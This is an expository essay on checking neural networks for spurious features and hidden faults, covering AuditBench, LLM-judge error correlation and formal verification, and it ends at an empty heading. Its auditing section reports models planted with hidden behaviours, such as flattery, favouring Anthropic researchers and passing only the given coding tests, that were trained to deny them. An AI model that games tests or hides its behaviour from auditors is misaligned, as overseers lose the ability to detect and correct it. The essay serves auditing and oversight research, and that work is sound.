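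There is some evidence that the labeller and the reward model made similar judgements. The reward model scored the response people rejected above the one they chose in 26% of pairs. When the reward model ranked a pair correctly both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4-Turbo's labels favoured the response people chose 86% of the time. When the reward model was wrong both times, the labels favoured that response only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two networks interpret helpfulness and harmlessness similarly to each other but differently from people, though they also attribute part of the disagreement to unclear examples in the dataset. If the networks do share errors, the labeller will be least useful where the reward model is wrong.

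### Concepts read from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, claim to find spurious correlations automatically, "without human annotation". They study vision transformers with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict what parts of each layer compute, using a few active units from that layer and earlier ones. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs a layer's activations. The connections between the transcoder's units are fixed after training. Chen and colleagues treat the units as concepts and the connections as a "concept circuit".

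For a class such as "hummingbird", they pick a unit that strongly influences the network's score for that class. For each earlier unit, they then measure how strongly it connects to the chosen unit and how often the two are active together in pictures of hummingbirds.

| Connection | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "Causal" | "Spurious" |
| Weak | "Non-discriminative" | No name |

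The search flagged a unit for bird feeders in the hummingbird class and one for graffiti in the freight car class. Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both properties by having people look through pictures, so the examples are credible. But two classes are too few to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues warn that large weights can arise through interference between units that rarely activate together, and the search looks for this same pattern.

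A person supplies the names "bird feeder" and "graffiti" after looking at the pictures that activate each unit most. Chen and colleagues list this need for human inspection among their limitations. The search also uses pictures that people have already labelled as hummingbirds or freight cars. "Without human annotation" therefore describes only the step that flags a unit.

Their definition of "spurious" is a bigger problem. A network that relies on grass to recognise cows would have a strong connection from its grass unit to its cow unit, and the two would often be active together because most cow photographs show grass. The method would then label grass "causal". Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three collections to reduce bias, but this helps only if at least one collection lacks the correlation. The method could also label udders spurious if only a few pictures show them.

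Learned concepts can also inherit bias from the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a system that learned its own concepts from dashcam images. Background features dominated, and the system ignored red lights.

The concept circuits themselves seem to capture something the networks use. When Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important concepts for a class with their average values, the accuracy of one network, CLIP, fell from 60% to 22%. Removing random concepts didn't lower it. They also used concept circuits to repair a classifier on the bird pictures, raising its accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%. For this, they compared pictures with land and water backgrounds, so they already knew which property to remove.

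### Auditors and planted behaviours

A language model can also investigate another model by chatting with it or by reading descriptions of its activations. These descriptions can come from a language model such as an activation oracle, which takes the investigated model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A plausible answer may still be wrong, so researchers test such tools on models with a planted behaviour.

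For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were general, such as flattering every user, while others depended on a property that should make no difference. For example, one version gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The team also trained every version not to admit to its behaviour.

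The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each version, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model decided whether any guess was right. The table gives the success rate with some of the tools, over 16 runs per version.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering of activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
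| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and replies continued from openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuations of plain text written by a helper model | 58.0% |

Having the model write the user's messages exposed its bias towards Anthropic researchers. The invented users often said that they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it through chat alone.

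Tools that read or changed activations helped less. Some versions had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the stronger kind, they lowered it by three to four points. Some of these tools still helped in particular cases. On versions that were sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the text-only tools reached 15.

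Even a correct description didn't always lead to the right answer. One version cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Other tools produced false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the auditor then spent its time investigating them.

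The success rate also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which combination best resembles a future model with a real hidden tendency, and that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in training.

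These rates give little evidence about false alarms. A run counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, and every version in the test had something to find, so an auditor would not be penalised for never declaring a model clean. A model can also confess to behaviour that nobody planted. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a model with no planted behaviour. When pressed to name a goal, it often made one up, such as increasing user engagement or promoting its fictional developer. A judge checked its answers for confessions to each of the 14 AuditBench behaviours. It counted up to 16.5% of the answers as confessions for each of two behaviours, and at most 1.5% for each of the other 12.

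The planted answers need checking as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller language model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified Qwen model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. An auditor may fail on one of the other six because the behaviour is weak or absent. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the unmodified Llama model in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests.

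*AgentDecept* (2026) reports both detection and false-alarm rates, though for behaviour that judges had labelled, not for planted behaviour. It replayed records of Gemini through another AI system, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a linear probe to GLM's activations to detect falsified statements. The AUC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

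The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of turns. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, a harmless record of 20 turns would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of setting off at least one alarm, if errors on different turns were independent.

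## The circularity of checking one network with another

A neural checker is a learned model too, so it can rely on spurious properties of its own. Suppose a developer wants to detect cow classifiers that rely on the background. She trains 100 classifiers that do and 100 that don't, then trains a checker to tell them apart. If she trained the background-reliant classifiers for longer, the checker may have learned to detect long training instead.

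The word "circular" covers three separate faults in such a check. One is a regress. To trust the checker, the developer has to know which features it learned, which is what she wanted to find out about the classifiers. She could use another network to examine the checker, but then she would have to trust that network too.

The checker and the classifier may also fail on the same inputs. Suppose a vision model has to confirm that each edited picture still shows a cow, much as one language model confirmed the labels of edited texts in UNMASK. If the vision model relies on grass, it will fail to recognise many of the cows that the developer moved to sand, and she will discard those pictures as bad edits. Those are the pictures on which a classifier that relies on grass would have changed its answer. Knowing the vision model's average error rate wouldn't help her much, because the harm depends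 on which pictures it gets wrong.

Finally, the checker may determine which properties count as essential without anyone noticing. A language model asked to list the spurious properties of cow photographs might omit pasture because it treats pasture as part of what such photographs show. That may suit the classifier's intended use, but the developer didn't make the decision.

### Which collection is this picture from?

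These faults arose in a dispute about how much large photograph collections differ. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three collections a picture came from. The collections were YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (images from an archive of web pages). If all three were fair samples of the visual world, nobody could tell them apart. With a million training pictures from each, the network classified 84.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

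To test whether the network had only memorised pictures, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone. With 1,000 pictures in each, the network learned every training label but classified only a third of new pictures correctly. With 100,000 in each, it couldn't learn even the training labels. The 84.7% accuracy must therefore come from some real difference between the collections, but this control can't determine whether that difference lies in what the pictures show or in how the files were produced.

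Liu and He addressed that question by distorting all the pictures and retraining the network. Accuracy was still 75% to 81% when they changed the colours, added noise, blurred the pictures or shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces such as those left by JPEG compression. The features it had learned were also somewhat useful for recognising objects. A linear classifier trained on them was right 27.7% of the time on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, compared with 6.7% when the features came from a network with random weights. Liu and He acknowledged that the form of the bias remained largely unclear.

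Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected picture size. The three collections have different typical sizes, and resizing every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before training leaves traces of the original size. A network with just 7,000 adjustable numbers had reached 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, far above the human average, which would be strange if the task required an understanding of content. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks with very different architectures and tested the suspicion in three ways:

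| Network | Ordinary pictures | Two-step resizing | Residual pictures | Small textures called DataComp | Large textures called CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 51.0% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% | 74.6% | 49.3% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% | 83.1% | 57.1% |

The textures were computer-generated patterns that depicted nothing. Some measured 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and others 640 × 640, which is more typical of CC. The networks classified 75–83% of the small textures as DataComp, but only 23–26% of the large ones. They were clearly responding to traces of size. However, a texture contains little else that a network could use, so a network that relied mostly on content when classifying real photographs might still respond to size in textures.

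In two-step resizing, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 × 112 pixels, then enlarged it to 224 × 224, which weakens the traces of its original size. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 percentage points. Shrinking also destroys small details of the content, such as lettering, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the traces alone. Liu and He's network, trained on a hundred times as many pictures, still reached 78.4% accuracy with pictures shrunk to 64 × 64.

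Saleknia and Sabokrou made the residual pictures by shrinking each picture to 224 × 224, enlarging it to its original size and taking the difference from the original. Networks trained only on these differences did better than networks trained on the pictures themselves. Shrinking removes fine detail, including the outlines of objects, so a residual picture still shows some of the content, although Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the residuals as pure effects of resizing. The result shows that fine detail is enough to identify the collection, but not how much a network trained on ordinary pictures uses that detail.

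Together, the tests make it very likely that the networks relied partly on traces of size. It is still unknown how much of the 84.7% would remain without those traces.

### Clustering with DINOv2

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou turned to another network. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled photographs, and its training rewarded it for giving the same features to differently cropped, resized and recoloured versions of a picture. Their method has four steps:

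1. Compute DINOv2's features for every picture.
2. Compress them to 20 numbers.
3. Group the pictures into three clusters of similar ones, without using the collections' names.
4. Match clusters to collections in the way that gives the most correct answers.

The result was 46.95%, and they concluded that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier work suggested. Yet a linear probe trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the collection correctly 66.91% of the time. The features therefore contain considerably more information about the collection than the clusters do, but it is unclear whether that extra information concerns content.

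Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that much of it may not. They enlarged pictures from DataComp with a super-resolution network and tried to separate the enlarged copies from the originals, which have the same content. Clustering was 50.01% accurate, no better than guessing, while a linear probe reached 76.61%. This is effectively a test with a planted property, and it shows that DINOv2 encodes resolution despite its training, which a linear probe can detect but clustering does not.

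But clustering can also miss a difference in content. Suppose two collections of pictures are each half indoor and half outdoor scenes, and people appear in 90% of the pictures in one collection and 10% in the other. Let the first feature be 5 for indoor scenes and −5 for outdoor ones, and the second be 1.5 for pictures with people and −1.5 for the rest. Grouping the pictures into two clusters separates indoor from outdoor scenes, because that difference is larger, so clustering identifies the collection 50% of the time. A linear probe uses the second feature and is right 90% of the time. This is the same pattern as in the super-resolution test, but here the collections differ only in content.

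This example would be easy with four clusters. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten clusters, and the clusters never matched the collections well. That is some evidence against a hidden difference in content, but photographs from the web vary in far more than ten ways. The method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 82% accuracy, but those classes are things like aeroplanes and frogs, and the differences between web collections could be much subtler.

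Saleknia and Sabokrou also repeated the clustering with larger versions of DINOv2 and with a differently trained network. The accuracy stayed between 46% and 47.3%, and they infer from this that the lack of separation is "an inherent property of the data". This follows only if the networks don't all miss the same properties. Saleknia and Sabokrou warn that DINOv2 may miss concepts that were rare in its training images.

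Using DINOv2 also determines what counts as content. The network is trained to give a close-up of a dog's paw the same features as a picture of the whole dog, so framing should make little difference to the clusters. But Saleknia and Sabokrou include "compositional themes" in their definition of content, and participants in Liu and He's study mentioned close-ups and single items as typical of DataComp. Framing also matters when a model trained on product photographs is used on street scenes. DINOv2's designers chose to discount framing when they decided which distortions the network should ignore, and they weren't trying to measure differences between datasets.

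A further check with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, is less informative than it looks. Among correctly clustered pictures, CLIP assigned 84% to 86% from each collection to the theme that Saleknia and Sabokrou had noticed there, such as outdoor views for YFCC. But if a cluster of outdoor views is matched to YFCC, the correctly clustered YFCC pictures are necessarily outdoor views, even if they make up only a small part of YFCC. CLIP's answers confirm that the clusters follow content, but they don't show that the collections differ in content as strongly as these percentages suggest.

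### What a second opinion adds

Some simple arithmetic shows what shared blind spots cost. Suppose that 30% of models like the developer's have a certain fault. A checker detects the fault in 90% of the models that have it and clears 95% of those that don't. If it clears her model, the probability that the model is faulty is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.695 ≈ 4.3%.

If a second checker is equally good and errs independently of the first, two clean verdicts reduce this to

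(0.3 × 0.1²) / (0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.5%.

If the second checker always gives the same verdict as the first, the probability stays at 4.3%. Between these extremes, if the checkers' misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Researchers have recently measured such correlations between language models that answer questions or judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, regardless of who built them.

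These shared errors distort how one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In one example from Goel, Strüber and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a large Qwen model marked other models' answers without a solution sheet. It judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

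A panel of judges can therefore be worth much less than its size suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to label 1,000 sentence pairs and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

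Newer models don't seem more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses, one of which was better according to trusted labels. Each model chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

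Question difficulty probably isn't the main reason LLM judges fail together, although even judges with nothing in common would fail together on hard questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) raises difficulty as a possible explanation for its own results, in which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset. Kohli compared the panel with simulated judges that erred independently on questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty and found almost no change in the correlation on the same kind of data.

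Wrong reference labels are a more serious problem for these measurements. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer counts as wrong, so accurate judges appear to err together. If three judges were each 92% accurate according to the labels, 3% of the labels were wrong, and the judges' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.36. Wrong labels account for a larger share of apparent errors when judges are more accurate, which could partly explain why correlation rises with accuracy.

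Nobody knows whether the same correlations hold for networks that look for spurious properties. If the 0.56 correlation held for both misses and false alarms, two clean verdicts in the example would leave a 2.7% chance of a fault, compared with 0.5% for independent checkers. Adding more checkers can't fully solve the problem. If there is a 5% chance that a fault is of a kind every available checker misses, no number of clean verdicts can bring the probability of a fault below 0.015/0.715, or about 2.1%.

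Majority voting can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the votes didn't show which one.

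### Calibration with planted properties

Planting a property can stop the regress, because the developer knows the right answer from having planted it, not from another checker.

Physicists faced a similar regress in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves. They needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, but they couldn't tell which detectors were good without already knowing the answer. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that calibration breaks the circle. Experimenters can send an artificial pulse of known strength into a detector and see whether it responds, without assuming anything about whether real waves exist. Collins objected that this works only if the artificial pulse is enough like a real signal.

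Both points apply to checkers. If a checker finds 45 of 50 planted properties, the developer can estimate that it detects 90% of properties like these, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. This estimate doesn't require trust in the checker, but it does depend on the assumption that the checker responds to natural spurious properties as it does to planted ones. Suppose only 70% of natural faults resemble the planted ones, and the checker detects 20% of the others. Its real detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, and the chance of a fault after a clean verdict is 12% instead of 4.3%.

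The developer can make this assumption more plausible by planting properties of many kinds and strengths. Saleknia and Sabokrou's super-resolution test showed that clustering ignores one artefact, and their CIFAR-10 test showed that it finds obvious differences in content. Neither test shows whether clustering would find a subtle difference in content, which was the point in dispute. Saleknia and Sabokrou could have tested this by removing half of the pictures with people from a random sample of YFCC and checking whether clustering could distinguish the remaining pictures from another random sample.

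Planted properties can also show whether two checkers share blind spots. If each checker misses 10 of 100 planted properties, both would miss about one of the same properties if their errors were independent, and the same ten if their errors were identical. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and the errors they share.

Before planting a spurious property, the developer must declare that the model shouldn't use it. She therefore has to decide what is essential, since planting the property doesn't reveal this.

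### Checkers of different kinds

The developer could instead look for checkers that are unlikely to miss the same faults. This assumes that their differences affect the faults she cares about. A different architecture doesn't ensure this. Saleknia and Sabokrou's three networks were a convolutional network, a transformer and a hybrid of the two, and all three responded to traces of size in much the same way.

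Using a checking model from a different developer isn't enough to make its errors independent either. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same company. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small, openly available one, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, yet the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

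A weak but independent second checker can be more useful than a strong one whose errors are correlated with the first checker's. In the earlier example, suppose the second checker detects only half of the faults, errs independently of the first and raises equally few false alarms. Two clean verdicts then leave a 2.3% chance of a fault, slightly less than the 2.7% left when the second checker detects 90% of the faults but its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's.

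The developer may be able to measure how different two models are before she uses them as checkers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the texts that 38 models wrote in response to the same prompts. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, the distance between two texts is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

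where xy is the two texts joined together. The distance is small when one text helps to compress the other, which means that they share patterns. After correcting for how often each character occurs, Tieman and Markou found that the most distant pairs of models shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the closest pairs did, on questions unrelated to the prompts. The relationship was fairly weak once they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, so the distance is better for choosing between candidate checkers than for showing that two are independent.

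Even models of different kinds can make the same mistakes if they receive the same misleading input. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 high-confidence errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language model. Three language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The wording of the criterion may have pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another, in which case the models shared the error because they had all read the same text.

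This suggests adding a check that isn't a neural network, such as a permutation test or a program that compares file formats. When the check runs also matters. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system that calls a symbolic solver when five models split three to two, which saves effort on easy cases. But if all five models make the same mistake, they agree, and the solver doesn't run.

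### A strong prover and a simple verifier

Computer scientists have studied a different approach, the interactive proof, in which an untrusted prover with great computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The rules ensure that a dishonest prover will almost always fail, however powerful it is. The regress then ends at the verifier, which can be simple enough for people to understand fully.

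*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to learned models. Suppose a company sells the developer a classifier and claims that its error is at most ε above that of the best classifier of a certain type. She has her own random sample of labelled pictures but lacks the resources to repeat the training. About 15,000 pictures are enough to estimate the classifier's error to within one percentage point with 90% probability, however large the network is. But an error of 15% could be excellent or terrible, depending on the lowest error that classifiers of that type can achieve.

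The company can help by supplying a certificate. Suppose the permitted classifiers are rules of the form "cow if the brightness exceeds t", and the company offers the rule with t = 0.5, which has an error of 15%. It points out that 15% of all pictures are cows with brightness below 0.4 and another 15% are camels with brightness above 0.4. Any rule with t at or above 0.4 gets all those cows wrong, and any rule with t below 0.4 gets all those camels wrong. So no rule can have an error below 15%. The developer only has to check two percentages on her own sample, and a false certificate would fail this check.

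Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some types of classifier, verification needs far fewer samples than learning. For others, the prover has to request labels for inputs it chooses, while the verifier needs only random samples. They also construct a type for which verification needs almost as many samples as learning.

The guarantee concerns the classifier's error on the distribution the verifier samples from. Like any test of accuracy, it can't expose a classifier that relies on the background if animal and background always match in that distribution. The method therefore assumes that the developer can obtain correctly labelled samples from the situations that matter. If the spurious property is unknown, she would have to do this without knowing what to vary.

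In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) ask the same kind of question about a model's answer to a single input. Proving that an answer is correct requires a definition of correctness that a verifier can apply. If a model factors a large number, a short program can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Nobody has written a comparable program that defines when a photograph shows a cow.

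### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the question of which features a model uses. In its system, a classifier called Arthur has to classify a picture from one small piece alone. Merlin selects pieces to help Arthur give the correct class, while Morgana selects pieces to make Arthur give the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them selected the piece and may answer "don't know".

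Morgana is necessary because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise develop a code. If the task is to tell boats from islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky, Merlin could send a piece of sea for each boat and a piece of sky for each island. Arthur would then always be right, though neither sea nor sky distinguishes the classes. Morgana can exploit this code by sending a piece of sky from a picture of a boat, so that Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to send pieces that show the boat or the island.

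Developers can measure completeness and soundness on test pictures. Completeness is how often Arthur is right when Merlin chooses the piece, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur give the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if both are high, the pieces Merlin sends must be informative about the class.

One condition concerns how features are spread over the pictures. In an example from the paper, one class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with six fruits. The other class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. Every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so no single one helps to identify the class. Yet if Arthur treats any fish as evidence for the first class and any fruit as evidence for the second, he fails on only two of the 14 pictures. Completeness and soundness can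 therefore be high even when the features are uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues measure how uneven the spread is with a quantity called the asymmetric feature correlation, and their guarantee weakens as it grows. It is 6 in this example and hard to calculate for real datasets.

The other condition is that Morgana must be good enough, relative to Merlin, at finding misleading pieces. Morgana may be a neural network too, so a high measured soundness could mean either that no misleading pieces exist or that this Morgana didn't find them. The developer now has to trust only Morgana's relative strength, so the regress is smaller than before, but it remains. Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bounds on small datasets, including handwritten digits, where they could check the features' information directly. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from pieces of a picture to concepts,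 so the developer also has to trust whatever extracted the concepts.

Even if both conditions hold, they guarantee only that a feature is informative, not that it is essential. If every cow stands on grass and no camel does, Merlin can send a patch of grass for each cow. Morgana has no grass to send from a picture of a camel, so both completeness and soundness can be perfect. A person who looks at the patches would see the grass and could object, but this safeguard fails for properties that people can't see. For example, a patch that shows a cow's head may also carry traces of the picture's resolution, and Arthur may be responding to those.

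## What a formal proof can and cannot guarantee

A developer who edits the backgrounds of 3,000 pictures and sees no change in the model's answers can conclude only that such changes are rare among pictures like those. Formal verification aims to rule them out completely. A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and tries to prove that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

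The set X can contain infinitely many inputs, including pictures that nobody has taken. The verifier works from the network's weights instead of a sample of its outputs, so the limit Shah and Peters proved for statistical tests doesn't apply to it.

### Bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a cow classifier has only two inputs. One is c, which measures how cow-like the animal's shape is, and the other is s, the background, from −1 for pure sand to 1 for pure grass. The classifier computes

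score = ReLU(c + 0.2s) − ReLU(0.5 − 0.2s)

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. ReLU(z), a very common component of neural networks, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

For an animal with c = 1, the first term stays between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7 as s varies from −1 to 1. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. This short calculation proves that the classifier outputs "cow" on every background, even though s can take infinitely many values.

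For an animal with c = 0.85, the first term can fall to 0.65, so the lower bound on the score is 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05. The score reaches this bound on pure sand, where s = −1, and is 0.75 on pure grass. The classifier therefore labels the same animal a cow on grass but not on sand, and the verifier can report pure sand as a counterexample.

A bound can be negative even when no counterexample exists. If the second term becomes ReLU(0.5 + 0.2s) and c stays at 0.85, the bound is still 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05, but the two effects of the background now cancel, and the score is 0.35 for every s. The bound is too low because it combines the worst value of each term, although no single background produces both. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range of s in half. Between −1 and 0, the first term is at least 0.65 and the second at most 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the first is at least 0.85 and the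 second at most 0.7. The score is therefore at least 0.15 in both halves, which completes the proof.

The proof for the original classifier at c = 1 covers only the label. The classifier's score still varies from 0.1 to 0.9 with the background, so its confidence depends heavily on s.

The proof is also limited to the property s. Suppose the classifier has a third input t for resolution, which adds 0.3t to the first term, and the verifier keeps t at 0. The proof still holds, but a low-resolution picture on sand, with t = −1 and s = −1, scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. LEACE's guarantee is similarly limited, since it covers all linear probes but no others.

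If the spurious property is an input of its own, a verifier can test for reliance on it directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) defines a network f as fair if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex or race. This test suits a table of loan applicants with a column for sex, though a model that passes could still infer sex from another column, such as first name. In a photograph, the background is spread over thousands of pixels, so no single input represents it.

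### What verification costs

Each ReLU in a network is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would reduce to linear formulas, which a verifier can handle well with standard algorithms. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Problems in this class have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, every clause requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

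1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

for each clause, which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results. The total can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment of true and false satisfies them all, so a verifier that could always decide this quickly would also solve every puzzle quickly.

Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of their states could mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their program split a ReLU into its two states only when it had to, and could ignore many ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The worst case matters more when someone has built a network to deceive, and cryptographic results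 rule out a practical method that detects every deliberately hidden dependence.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Some of the original aircraft proofs took days, but at an annual competition in 2026, three programs settled all 186 standard questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines repeated splitting with bounds that track how terms depend on the same inputs. The table shows some of its results.

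| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Distance, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Digit classifier with an image generator | 342,000–855,000 | How far a given digit is slanted | 72 of 72 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to every pixel of a given picture | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel of a given picture, by up to 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 of 200 |

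The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The transformers were hard to verify even though their designers had reduced them to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Small changes to every pixel

Unlike the earlier checks, a proof that covers every pixel at once doesn't require a list of properties. If no change of up to 1/255 per pixel can alter the model's answer, then no trace that faint can alter it, even if no one can see it or has named it.

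A proof that a model's answer stays the same under small pixel changes does not cover replacing the grass behind a cow with sand, which changes the pixels much more. A developer can't simply allow larger changes, because large enough changes could also turn the cow into a camel, and then the answer should change. The proof also applies only to pictures close to the ones she supplies.

Even small changes are hard to guard against. The competition included image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any such change. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

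### Errors in the verifier

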